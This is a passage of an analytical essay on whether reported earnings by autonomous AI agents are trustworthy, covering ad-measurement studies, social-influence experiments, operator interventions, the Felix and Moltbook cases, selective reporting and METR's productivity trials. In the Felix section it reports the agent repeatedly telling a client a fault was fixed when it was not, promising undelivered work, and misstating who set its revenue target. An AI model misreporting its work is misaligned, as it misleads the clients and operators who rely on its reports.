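A lift of 5% means that out of every 105 buyers, 100 would have bought without the campaign and five would not. An analyst who estimated the lift at 24% would credit the campaign with about 20 of the same 105 buyers. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023), the published version, reports slightly different medians but reaches the same conclusion.

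The estimates are too high because the people who see an ad are not a random sample. They spend more time online, and Facebook's software selects them partly because it predicts that they will buy. Gordon and colleagues had richer data than almost any advertiser and still couldn't correct for this. An operator's audience selects itself in a similar way, since people who open a post about an AI earning money for its own computer were already among the most likely customers for a pack of AI prompts.

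Even so, the size of the error at Facebook is a poor guide to the error for a new agent's shop. The methods were more accurate in campaigns aimed at new customers, and in those where few people would have bought without the ad. An unknown prompt pack is an extreme case, since hardly anyone would buy it without hearing about it somewhere. An operator's first promotion is more likely to get too little credit than too much, because its readers come back through searches, bookmarks and private messages, and the sale is credited to the last recorded step. At eBay that step was an ad, so the ads looked more effective than they were. For an agent with a famous operator, it may be a search or a direct visit, so customers appear to have found the shop on their own.

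### How many customers a test needs

Random assignment removes the bias, but the estimate can still be too imprecise to show whether the ads made money. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments by large American retailers and financial firms, which had spent $2.8 million on the ads. In the typical experiment, the confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a campaign that lost half its cost could look the same as one that earned a healthy profit.

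The trouble is that most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. In an earlier version, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), Lewis and Rao work through a representative campaign. Average sales are $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75. To earn a 25% return, the ads have to raise average sales by 35 cents. With N people in each group, the expected test statistic is

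t = √(N/2) × (0.35 / 75)

Researchers usually want t to be well above 2. With a million people in each group, t is 3.30, which is good enough. With 100,000 in each group, t is only 1.04, and the test would miss this profitable campaign 74% of the time. Lewis and Rao conclude that an informative experiment typically needs more than ten million person-weeks of data, where a person-week is one person observed for one week.

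Lewis and Rao warn that their results may not apply to small firms or new products, so the results don't necessarily rule out experiments by hobbyists. I think an operator has one advantage over a department store, which is that the effect may be large enough to detect more easily. The store is looking for a 5% change in sales that would mostly happen anyway, whereas replacing an agent with a crude script might halve or double a new product's sales.

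In the earlier example, 1% of visitors would buy the agent's product and 0.5% would buy the substitute's. By the standard formula, an operator who wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level needs about 4,700 visitors for each version. A popular Reddit post could bring that many, but a site with 15 views has far too few for the test. Comparing revenue instead of the number of buyers would take more visitors, because one person who pays $185 counts about as much as fifteen who pay the $12 asking price.

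### Early attention and what it sets off

An operator's post can send people to the shop, and it can also change what later visitors do there, because they can see that others have already downloaded, followed or paid. Earendel's website, for example, showed its revenue live. If early success attracts more success, an operator's first promotion could affect sales long after people stop clicking on his post.

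In a classic experiment, described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were each placed in one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

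When people could see the counts, the hits became bigger and harder to predict. One song, "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, came first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered somewhat. The songs people liked best without seeing any counts rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but luck could make a big difference to the rest.

The website supplied every song with an audience, so the experiment cannot show how a product gets noticed, which is mainly what an operator's post achieves. It is more informative about what happens once visitors have arrived and see a counter. It suggests that the same agent selling the same product to them could end up with quite different totals in two otherwise identical weeks.

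Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested something closer to artificial promotion by reversing the popularity ranking on a similar site, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false ranking partly came true. The very best songs eventually recovered their popularity, but people downloaded less music overall, perhaps because the ranking steered them towards songs they didn't enjoy.

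A much smaller push, a single upvote, can also have a measurable effect. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) studied a social news site where readers vote on each other's comments. Over five months, they randomly gave one upvote to some of 101,281 new comments. The first person to read one of these upvoted comments was 32% more likely to upvote it too, and its final score was 25% higher on average. A random downvote had no lasting effect, because other readers offset it.

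Glenski and Weninger (2017), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar test on Reddit, where Earendel's operator had his success. A random upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average but had no such effect on comments. Random downvotes lowered the scores, contrary to the earlier result. Reddit moves posts up the page when they gain votes, so part of the 11% may come from more people seeing the post.

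Voting is free and buying is not, so an effect on upvotes may not carry over to sales. Even if it did, an effect of 11% or 25% would be very small compared with the difference between an audience of a dozen and one of 200,000. Herding of this kind could add to what an operator's post achieves, but it doesn't explain how an agent gets from no audience to a large one.

The experiment most comparable to a shop used real money. In *Field Experiments of Success-Breeds-Success Dynamics*, van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014) chose 200 new projects with no backers on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and donated to a random half of them. Of the projects that received a donation, 70% went on to attract another backer, compared with 39% of the rest. Early support also helped in their experiments with online petitions, product reviews and awards for Wikipedia editors. Larger gifts, however, did little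 more than small ones.

An operator who buys the first copy himself, or asks a friend to, gives the agent a similar start. Kickstarter backers often pay because they want a project to succeed, like the people who paid for Earendel's free prompts. I expect a weaker effect on customers who only want a useful document. Attracting one more backer is also a small gain, and the experiment doesn't show that a small gift can make a failing project succeed.

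If most of the benefit comes from the first bit of support, as the finding about larger gifts suggests, an operator testing an agent alone can't make his promotion harmless by keeping it small. A few early purchases by friends could change how strangers respond, and he could easily leave those purchases out of the write-up.

An undeserved head start may not last. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed earlier experiments in which people initially favoured the worse option, and ran a new one in which participants believed that everyone before them had chosen the worse option. In each case the better option gained ground over time. A weak product that sells because of its operator's publicity should therefore eventually lose its advantage if customers can judge its quality and the experiment runs long enough, but Earendel reached its goal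 in seven days, which may have been too short a time for this to happen.

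## Who did the work: the operator's share in the agent's output

Even if an operator could prove that every customer came for the product and not for the story about the agent, the agent might still deserve little of the credit. A person may have chosen the product, corrected the sales page or thrown away nine worse versions of it. Readers usually have to infer how much a person did from the operator's passing remarks.

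### Autonomy and capability

An agent's autonomy depends on which decisions it made. An agent running a shop may set the price but not choose the product, or write every post but publish only those its operator approves. A single number can't show this division, so the most useful description of the agent's autonomy lists each decision and who made it.

An agent's capability is separate from how much it did by itself. An agent can make every decision itself and lose all its money, and a coding agent can turn a detailed specification into excellent software without having decided anything about what to build. So even if an agent made $10,000, that doesn't mean it did so by itself.

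An operator who leaves decisions to an agent may still end up making them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives an AI model tools, memory files and a "heartbeat" that wakes it on a schedule. These agents rarely used the heartbeat to start anything, and they asked their operators for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. Most actions that looked autonomous depended on a person who had noticed a failure, restarted a job or triggered the heartbeat by hand. Technical problems may explain some of this, but the agents behaved the same way after the researchers had fixed the setup.

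### Five kinds of intervention

An intervention is any human action during the run that changes what the agent does or can do. Interventions differ greatly in how they affect claims about the agent.

| Kind | Examples | What remains of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling | Opening an account, pasting in a key, passing an identity check | The agent can do this once someone has given it access |
| Corrective | Spotting an error, rewriting the instructions | The agent can do this with a supervisor who notices mistakes |
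| Strategic | Choosing the product or the market | The agent can carry out a plan, but may not be able to find one |
| Selective | Approving some output and discarding the rest | The agent sometimes produces work this good |
| Promotional | Posting about the experiment, giving interviews | The agent's work may be good, but the sales figures don't measure it |

Enabling interventions do the least to weaken the claim that the agent did the work, and most interventions in the App Store trial were of this kind. A person who solves a CAPTCHA for an agent hasn't told it what to sell. But an operator who lends the agent an account with 50,000 followers has promoted it as well as given it access.

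A correction may fix one mistake or change the agent permanently. If the operator adds a rule to the agent's instructions, the agent has that rule in every later success, and anyone who wants to repeat the result will need it too. Corrections also hide failures. A week without complaints could mean that the agent made no mistakes or that the operator caught them all.

An operator can make an agent look much better than it is by choosing which of its posts to publish. Suppose one in five of the agent's posts is any good, and the operator can tell which. If the agent drafts five and he publishes the best, the chance that the published post is good is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, rather than 20%.

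The number of times the operator intervened and the hours he spent are poor measures of his share in the output. An instruction like "Sell something to people who run agents" takes a few seconds to type and may affect the result more than solving fifty CAPTCHAs.

### Felix

Felix, an OpenClaw agent, took in far more than Earendel's $880.30, and both Felix and its operator, the writer and entrepreneur Nat Eliason, have answered questions about who did what. In Bankless' *Building a Million Dollar Zero Human Company with OpenClaw* (2026), Eliason recalls that his articles about OpenClaw were getting hundreds of thousands of views before the agent had a name. A post with a picture of the computer the agent ran on got about a million.

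Around the start of February 2026, Eliason gave his agent, Felix, its own account on X. That night, according to his account in Mixergy's *How Nat Eliason’s OpenClaw earned $177,417*, he asked Felix for a product it could make entirely by itself and went to bed. By morning Felix had built a website and written a 29-page guide, priced at $29, to putting an OpenClaw agent to work in a business. Only the keys for the payment service Stripe were missing, so Eliason supplied them and approved the launch without reading the guide. Felix announced it on X, and Eliason thinks it made over $1,000 that first day, which would be about 35 copies.

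The operator mostly enabled Felix's work that night. He had set the terms, but he says the idea of a guide was "pretty much all him", meaning Felix. He also approved the work without looking at it, so his approval did little to select for quality. Few people could have written a guide, built a shop for it and opened for business overnight.

Felix is harder to credit with attracting the buyers, since its account was new. Andrew Warner, who interviewed Eliason for Mixergy and has known him for years, said that "people like me were following" when the guide went on sale, and that he bought it. He also found it "such a thin piece of work" that he could tell Eliason hadn't edited it. Nobody could read the guide before paying, so its quality can't explain the first day's sales. Talon, an agent without a well-known operator, had hardly any followers to sell to.

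Some of what the guide taught came from Eliason, though he didn't write it. He told Bankless that the guide explained everything "we had done" to make Felix work so well. That included a memory system based on note-taking methods he knew from years of writing about productivity.

Some buyers complained on X that the guide wasn't worth the money. Eliason forwarded their posts to Felix and asked what it thought. Felix agreed with them, expanded the guide and emailed the new version to everyone who had bought it. The guide eventually reached 66 pages. Eliason's correction was light, because the customers supplied the criticism and the agent did the rewriting. It is unclear whether Felix would have found the complaints without him.

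Eliason contributed more to the later products. He and Felix discussed what OpenClaw users would need next and settled on Claw Mart, a marketplace for instruction files that other people's agents can use. Eliason said the product ideas came from problems that he and Felix kept running into, when he would remark that the solution could be a product. He also approved Felix's posts on X before they went out, because some were "dumb" or gave away private information.

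Warner also interviewed Felix and printed the full answers in his newsletter, The Next New Thing. When he asked where Eliason was exaggerating Felix's autonomy, Felix replied, "He's not lying, but he's telling the highlight reel". It said that "Nat writes the plan", that the strategy was largely his, and that it could suggest a price change or a new kind of product but could not act on either suggestion. At the time, it was waiting for information that only Eliason had.

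These answers are weaker evidence than they look. Warner's question presupposed some exaggeration, and language models tend to give answers that fit a question's premise. Felix also said that the $1 million revenue target was its own, but Eliason told Bankless that he had set it. Felix's account of the strategy is believable mainly because it matches Eliason's own description of how products came about.

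The most informative part of the business was a service that went badly, in which Felix offered to set up and maintain an agent for a client for $2,000 plus $500 a month. About a hundred people enquired, but only about six had paid by late March, bringing in about $12,000. Felix lost track of what clients had told it and promised things it didn't do. It told one client three times that a fault was fixed when it wasn't. Eliason added a compulsory checklist to its memory, and by Felix's account the next such job went smoothly. Eliason still paused the service and passed most of the enquiries to a partner.

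The operator's publicity brought in a hundred enquiries, more than the agent could handle, which exposed a limit that an unknown agent would never have reached. A client who pays every month finds out whether the agent remembers her, while a buyer of a guide doesn't, because the sale is over in a minute.

### The published totals

Within a few months, sources put Felix's earnings at anywhere from $14,718 to over $300,000. *Full Tutorial* (Yang, 2026), a podcast with Eliason, gave the lowest figure. OpenClaw Report, an unsigned website, reported the highest from an interview by Alex Lieberman. The totals differ mainly in their dates and in whether they include cryptocurrency.

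| Date in 2026 | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February (Yang) | $14,718 | About three weeks of sales, with over $100,000 in cryptocurrency mentioned separately |
| 4 March (Bankless) | About $165,000 | About $75,000 in ordinary money and $90,000 in the cryptocurrency ether |
| Early March (OpenClaw Report) | About $195,000 | $100,570 through Stripe and $94,973 in ether |
| Late March (The Next New Thing) | $177,417 | Sales only |
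| Later, date unknown (OpenClaw Report) | Over $300,000 | No breakdown |

The total seems to fall during March because the later figure leaves out the ether. Adding $94,973 to $177,417 gives about $272,000. If sales continued at March's pace, the combined figure would have passed $300,000 in early April, so the highest total may well be right. But OpenClaw Report also repeats the viral claim that Felix made $300,000 in a month, which none of the breakdowns supports.

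The ether should not count as business revenue. Eliason told Bankless that someone in the cryptocurrency community had launched a token for Felix and assigned the fees to Eliason before he told the agent to run a company. The ether apparently came from those fees, paid by traders who were speculating on the agent's fame. The token did not result from any decision by Felix. Eliason said that anything that earns money only by pumping a coin is "not a business".

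Promotion helped raise total sales from about $15,000 at the time of Yang's podcast to about $75,000 by the time of the Bankless interview, which appeared ten days later. Both were presumably recorded somewhat earlier. Eliason said that the podcast "drove a ton of attention to Felix" and led to some "insane sales days". Claw Mart and the setup service were new at the time and must also account for some of the increase.

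Felix sold agent products to people who follow agents. Of the $177,417, the guide and some ready-made agent "personas" brought in $76,444, and the files that Felix sold on Claw Mart brought in another $80,991. Claw Mart's own income was $19,512, but that seems to include the $12,000 or so from the setup service, which would leave only about $7,500 in fees from other sellers. An app called Polylogue made $470. Many customers had probably seen Eliason's posts and wanted an agent like his. In that market the agent's fame was part of the product, so the figures are weak evidence of how well it would sell products unrelated to agents.

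It is hard to tell how long the sales lasted. *OpenClaw is an AI beast* (2026), a blog post from 20 May, cites Eliason's dashboard for "almost $200,000 in sales in about two months". The figure probably dates from late March or early April, which fits "about two months" better than May does. If it was still the total in May, sales had nearly stopped after March, much as they did for HustleGPT.

There is still substantial evidence in Felix's favour. Customers paid through Stripe, and Eliason published the revenue on a live dashboard. He had a full-time job at a school and says he sent Felix voice notes when he had a few minutes, wrote no code and never looked at its inbox. He put the total cost at about $1,500, including the computer. One of Felix's assistant agents answered 80 to 90% of the support emails without passing them on. When Eliason suggested running a vending machine as a publicity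 stunt, Felix advised that the money would be better spent on Claw Mart, and Eliason dropped the idea for the time being.

For two months, under light supervision, Felix fixed faults on the website, replaced missing download links and kept its guide up to date. This work didn't depend on the operator's fame or on where the customers came from. Felix needed only light supervision partly because Eliason had already put in what he called "a ton of work". Every night since early January, Felix had reviewed the day's conversations and changed one thing about its own setup, and Eliason sometimes told it to try a different solution. Someone who installed OpenClaw today and gave it the same amount of attention would start without that earlier work and those accumulated changes.

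### Inferring the human's part from timing

Eliason has been open about his role. When an operator isn't, outsiders have to infer that role from the agent's behaviour. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to do this for thousands of agents from the times of their posts.

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Within days its agents were debating whether they were conscious, founding a religion about crustaceans and declaring humanity obsolete, and newspapers around the world reported it. Security researchers then found that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and that a person with an agent's key could post as that agent.

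Li's method relies on the heartbeat. Moltbook's instructions told agents to check the site every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person who prompts it whenever he feels like it will break the rhythm. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

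An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which also average four hours, scores 1.5. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%), accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced (54.8%) and the rest as unclear. Li also looked for the first account to post about each of six viral topics, including consciousness, the religion and the manifestos against humanity. None of the six clearly began with an account that posted at regular intervals.

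These percentages cover only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, out of 55,932. Nobody knew which posts people had prompted, so Li had to test the method indirectly. In the first version of the abstract, Li wrote that the timing "converges with" separate evidence from the content of the posts and the owners of the accounts. In the later version, which uses more data, Li reports no significant association with either.

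This left an outage as the main test. Moltbook went offline after the security breach, and operators had to log their agents in again by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-driven accounts came back first. Elsewhere Li says that the regular accounts came back first, supposedly because they needed no new login, and takes this as support for the method too. The outage can't test the method if either order would confirm it.

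The outage may have distorted the scores. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for ten days, apart from one gap of 44 hours, would score about 1.1 and count as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but not the gap left by the outage. The length of the outage is also in doubt, because Li puts it at 44 hours but gives start and end times that are 68 hours apart. The philosopher Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, quotes posts from 1 and 2 February, when the site should have been down.

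The larger problem is that irregular timing has many causes. Lewis accepts that very regular posting reveals a machine, but points out that an agent may post off schedule because another agent mentioned it, because the site limited its requests or because its owner closed the laptop. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment on Moltbook in which the researchers scheduled their own agents to run a session every 20 minutes. Each agent ran only about 400 of the 504 sessions scheduled per week. The researchers restarted some sessions by hand, which disturbed the timing without changing what the agents wrote.

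*Form Without Function* (2026) applies almost the same statistic to the 100 most active accounts and draws the opposite conclusion. All but one had irregular timing, but many acted more than once a minute, and the busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, which only software can achieve. The comparison isn't exact, because *Form Without Function* counted comments as well as posts, while Li left comments out so that quick replies wouldn't affect the scores.

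The two approaches seem to disagree about one agent. Li traces the talk of consciousness to a post about error correction on 28 January, from an account with irregular timing. The account was probably an agent called Dominus, since Lewis cites a Dominus post titled "Error Correction is Everywhere". That same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment less than half a second after its previous one. So at least some of this supposedly human-influenced account's output was automatic, though its owner could still have told it what to post about.

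Li is probably right that people were behind much of what made Moltbook famous, given how easily they could post as agents. But the 54.8% figure is the share of accounts with irregular timing, and nobody knows how many of those accounts had a person prompting them.

Even a perfect test for automatic posting wouldn't measure autonomy. Li found that four accounts had written about a third of the comments collected up to 5 February, nearly all of them on a single day. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Software did the posting, but Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts, and flooding the site was presumably that person's idea. More ordinary agents also follow a person's instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that an agent's owner writes the files that set its beliefs, topics and rules for posting.

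An agent on a schedule can choose which post to answer and what to write. Cobus Greyling, of the agent company Kore.ai, therefore goes too far when he says that "nothing happens without explicit human direction", a remark quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026). The owner's files determine some decisions and leave others open. The times of the posts don't show which are which, so a reader needs the files and a record of what the owner did during the run.

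### A "zero-person" company

In July 2026 Listen Labs, a company that sells interviews conducted by AI, announced what it called the first zero-person business. Contrary Research's *Listen Labs* puts the company's staff at over 80 that month. According to Listen Labs' *Our intern built the first zero-person business*, an intern told an agent to create a viral app using the company's interviews, and required it to use new image-generating AI models. In two weeks the agent ran 2,000 interviews and tested 100 ideas. Its first product scored people's looks from a photo, and 78% of those interviewed called such a score harmful. The agent turned the product into StyleFits, which recommends clothes and haircuts. It then cut the price, made the first report free and advertised on Meta's social networks, and more than 400 people paid.

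"Zero-person" is a false description of the labour involved. The agent couldn't show an identity document to open an advertising account or paste in the live keys for payments and data storage. When it needed a human, it wrote a task and a member of staff did it.

The phrase is closer to the truth as a description of who made the decisions. The intern's brief was a strategic intervention, because it fixed the kind of product and the method of research. Within that brief, the agent found the problem to solve, changed course after the bad reviews and set the price. The help Listen describes mostly enabled the agent to act, and the agent asked for it. Staff don't reduce an agent's autonomy by carrying out its instructions. But Listen doesn't list the tasks, so some may have involved more judgement than opening an account.

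StyleFits' customers are also easier to credit to the agent than Felix's were. Listen paid for the advertisements, but the agent tested the messages, made the images and launched the campaign, and most of the people who saw the advertisements had probably never heard of the experiment. More of the result was therefore the agent's own work, although StyleFits earned less than 1% of what Felix did. The advertising cost $2,000 and brought in $1,293. Each customer cost about $5 to win and paid a little over $3, before counting the cost of the computing or the 2,000 interviews.

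Listen also reports a mistake that nobody seems to have corrected. An early study contained a hint that people needed to trust the app before they would pay, but the agent built its first version without acting on it. It added privacy assurances only after finding the same thing again several studies later. If a member of staff had pointed this out on the first day, the app might have made more money, but readers would not have learned that the agent had overlooked its own research.

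## Which demonstrations are reported, and how

Suppose a careful operator ran a plain script beside the agent, with the same product and the same publicity, logged every intervention, and found that the agent sold twice as much. His result could still mislead people if forty other operators had made the same comparison, found no difference and told nobody. This is selective reporting, which happens when whether a result becomes public depends on what the result was. Unlike confounding, which hides the cause of the sales in a single run, selective reporting makes the runs people hear about unrepresentative of all the runs that took place, so careful work within one run can't correct for it.

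If 1,000 operators each compared an agent with an equally good script, using the usual 5% significance level, about 50 would find a significant difference by chance, and in about 25 of those the agent would come out ahead. If only those 25 published, readers would see 25 sound experiments with the same wrong result.

### Five successes in a thousand attempts

Most demonstrations have no comparison group, so a simpler calculation fits them better. Suppose 1,000 people each give an agent a small budget, and 1 in 200 makes a good sum, through luck or because the operator already has an audience. On average, five will succeed and write posts with the revenue in the title. Most of the other 995 will close the account and publish nothing. Someone who reads all five posts may conclude that agents usually make money, although 199 out of 200 attempts failed.

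The base rate is the share of all attempts, reported or not, that reach a given result. Here it is 0.5%. Nobody can read it off the published stories, because the mix of stories also depends on how often people publish each kind of result. If p is the base rate, s the chance that a success gets published and noticed, and f the same chance for a failure, then

share of successes among the stories = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

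Suppose five of about 1,000 attempts succeed. If every success gets noticed but only 1 in 100 failures does, readers will see five successes and about ten failures. A third of the stories will be successes, 67 times the true rate of 0.5%.

If agents were much better and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeeded, but people passed on only the five most impressive stories, readers would see much the same thing as before. The five stories are therefore poor evidence about whether agents succeed once in 200 attempts or once in 20.

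A second run could show whether a demonstration succeeded because of luck or because of the operator's audience. An operator who succeeded by luck would probably fail the next time, while one with 50,000 followers might well succeed again. Repeated success by the same person is therefore evidence against luck, but the followers could still explain it.

Among the early cases, the public list of HustleGPT ventures comes closest to providing a base rate, because it includes ventures that earned nothing. About 13% of those listed had proved that they made a dollar. But people chose to join the list, and anyone who gave up on the first evening probably never joined. A dollar is also a low threshold for a project with a $100 budget.

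### Stories about clever dogs

Psychologists had the same problem with stories about clever pets. In an 1898 study reprinted in *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) complained that books on the subject were "never about animal stupidity". He wrote that "dogs get lost hundreds of times and no one ever notices it", but that everybody hears about it when one dog finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers.

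Thorndike also distrusted the witnesses. He thought people like finding intelligence in animals, especially when the animal is their own or when they are telling the story to entertain. Both conditions hold for an operator who has named his agent and is writing for an audience.

The animal stories would have some faults even if the observer were perfect. Each concerned one animal, seen once under uncontrolled conditions, and nobody knew what the animal had learned before. Felix's first night in business has the last of these problems, because the agent had already spent about a month revising its own setup.

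Thorndike's remedy was to count trials instead of collecting stories. He shut hungry cats, dogs and chicks in boxes that they could open by a simple act, such as pulling a loop of cord. He tested several animals in each box, timed every escape, and recorded any animal that never learned to get out as a complete failure, so his results included failures as well as successes.

### Accounts of failure

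Operators often write about agents that earn nothing, because an agent that works day and night for no money makes a good story. The owner of a lost dog, by contrast, had little reason to write to a scientific magazine about the loss.

In *I Let an AI Agent Run My Business for 3 Days*, Profiterole describes an agent that produced 58 guides to foreign bureaucracy, more than 155 financial calculators and 394 pages meant to attract search traffic. It earned $3, from one person who apparently liked the story. The agent concluded that "narrative converts; tools do not, at this stage" and started a blog about its own failures, and the post links to that blog. One $3 payment is very little evidence for a new strategy, but under that strategy every honest report of failure becomes marketing. The figures are also a little inconsistent, since the post reports 365 cycles but a loop that runs every 20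 minutes completes 216 in three days.

WP Multitool's *My AI agent has been trying to make money for 15 days* reports no revenue from an agent whose latest product wrote personality profiles for cryptocurrency wallets. Twenty-seven people used it and none paid. In the post, the agent's operator links to the product and asks readers what the agent should try next. The length of the run is 15 days in the title but six in the text, perhaps because the operator updated only the title.

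In *Can an AI Agent Make Money on Its Own?*, Lu gave an agent $7 in cryptocurrency and the goal of earning $10,000. In three days it built 12 products but made no sales. It also submitted code for bounties, which are payments that software projects offer for completing tasks. The bounties came to about $3,100, and none had paid out. Lu notes that projects can take weeks to review a submission, so some of the money may still arrive.

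The operator in *I deployed an AI agent to chase a $5,000 bounty* (2026) entered an agent in an online arena for 17 hours. The agent joined 22 competitions, including a dating show, won none, spent 194 of its 200 credits and made no money. The post sends readers to a longer article.

These accounts help counter the idea that any agent left running will earn something. Three of the four attribute the failure to the difficulty of reaching customers, which fits what happened to Talon and to Volner's agent. But adding them to the success stories doesn't produce a base rate, because people publish a failure when it is funny or instructive, or when they have a product or a blog to show. An operator whose agent spent an evening stuck on a login page has little to write about. The f in the formula above is still unknown, and it is probably higher for elaborate failures than for dull ones.

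### How the figures are chosen

A write-up can also mislead through its choice of figures, even if they are all true. The most familiar example is reporting revenue without costs. Listen Labs mentions "100s of paying customers" in the opening of its post about StyleFits, but discloses only near the end that the advertising cost more than the app earned, and only in a closing note that staff helped. Someone who read only the opening would think the app had succeeded, when it had lost money.

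Percentages can hide how few cases there were. The General Intelligence Company makes Cofounder, software it wants to turn into a platform for companies run by agents. A figure of 28% for Cofounder 3, from December 2026, represented two of seven companies. Three companies would have made it 43%, and one would have made it 14%. Even if the seven were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 71%. Writing "two out of seven" would avoid suggesting precision that the data lack.

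A percentage can also hide how little money was involved. Skyfall AI, a start-up in San Francisco, bought three small online businesses and runs them with a group of agents called Steve. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that one business raised its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. Skyfall AI's press release doesn't give revenue in dollars for any of the three. The 127.7% could be a rise from $100 to $228 a month or from $100,000 to $228,000.

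Skyfall reported on all three businesses, which is better than announcing only the one that grew. Its press release describes the second business's revenue as "stabilized" after five years of decline and leaves out the 3% shortfall. In July the company had planned to buy one business and double its revenue within six months. With three businesses, it had three chances to reach that target.

Skyfall measured the growth of its best business "over the last quarter", but Steve had been running it for "over two months", so part of the growth may date from before the agents took over.

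Polsia uses AI agents to build and run companies for its customers. Its founder, Ben Cera, advertised a "run rate" of $10 million. A run rate assumes that income from a short period will continue at the same rate for a year, so $10 million can mean about $830,000 in one month. The AI Daily Brief had earlier reported a run rate of $1.5 million, "up $1M in a single week", which is a rise of about $83,000 in monthly income.

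Run rates make sense for a business whose customers stay, so Polsia's $10 million run rate should not be read as a forecast of a year's income. In Warner's *This guy says his agent-run company has a $10MM run rate*, Cera said that about half of Polsia's customers leave in the first month, and that some of the revenue, such as payments for domain names, doesn't recur. In *Polsia raised $30M*, an anonymous critic, not-chatgpt, calculated that only 0.04% of the paying customers would be left after a year. That is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that 48% leave every month, and customers who stay past the first month are likely to leave more slowly.

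Warner also suggested that few of the companies built with Polsia were making a lot of money. Cera replied that less than 10% of shops on Shopify, a platform for online stores, are profitable, and asked for more time. That is a reasonable defence of a new service, but it leaves out how many Polsia customers' companies earn anything. The anonymous critic used data from Polsia's website to put the number of active companies in May 2026 at 7,437 out of 118,683, or 6.3%. The critic is plainly hostile, and an active company may earn nothing, so this figure doesn't reliably show how many earn money either.

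When a demonstration earns little money, its operator can report attention or activity instead. The account of Savage Cards cited 130,000 impressions for its tweets, and some press coverage of HustleGPT dwelt on Fall's new followers. Lu's table of results lists $3,102 in bounties "claimed" before the $0 received. These numbers measure activity and attention, and would be results only if the goal had been to get attention.

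Human help is the easiest thing to leave out of a report, because nothing records it automatically. In the post, Lu promises "No human help" but doesn't explain who opened the accounts the agent used to submit code and publish articles. Skyfall, in its press release, invites founders to have their products run "100% autonomously", although a human owner sets the goals and approves the most important decisions. The release doesn't give the number of approvals.

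### The operator as a witness

In most one-person demonstrations, the only witness benefits if the agent looks good. An operator may sell a guide, a toolkit or the agent itself, or may want more followers. A company may have promised investors a success. The General Intelligence Company had raised $8.7 million by December 2025 and aimed to demonstrate a software company run entirely by agents by 2026 (Bowden, 2025, *The General Intelligence Company Raises $8.7M to Fully Automate Businesses*).

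*Thomas*, a start-up's Y Combinator launch page, warns that "selling the dream of running autonomous companies" can be profitable even if those companies never make money. The start-up has an interest in saying so, because it presents itself as the honest alternative. But the point is sound, because a service that charges a subscription gets paid whether or not its customers' agents earn anything.

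An honest operator with a financial interest still has a reason to stop the run at a good moment and choose the most flattering figure. An operator with nothing to gain can also be wrong about what AI did for him, as a randomised trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found in 2025.

METR asked experienced open-source developers to list the tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). Yet the developers believed that AI was speeding them up, as Bowley (2026) points out in *METR’s developer productivity research*.

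The 19% figure applies to the tools of early 2025. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and Bowley warns against presenting the original developers' result as proof of an 18% boost.

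METR considers these results unreliable because of a selection problem similar to the one in agent stories. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

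Developers seem somewhat able to predict which tasks AI will speed up. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the experiment's data and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

People's own estimates remain much higher than that. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast. Respondents also estimated that in March 2025 AI had already raised the value of their work to 1.3 times what it would have been without it. METR's first trial, which was under way that month, found a slowdown. Both findings can be right, because the survey covered other people and that estimate was of value, not speed. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this was because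 they knew how unreliable such impressions had been.

Statements like "I hardly did anything" or "this would have taken me a month" usually rest on the operator's memory alone, so they are much more prone to misjudgment than revenue taken from a payment service's records. The developers in METR's study knew their projects well and still misjudged how AI affected their working time. An operator who answers his agent's questions on his phone between other jobs is unlikely to judge his own time more accurately without a log.

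### Earnings claims and the law

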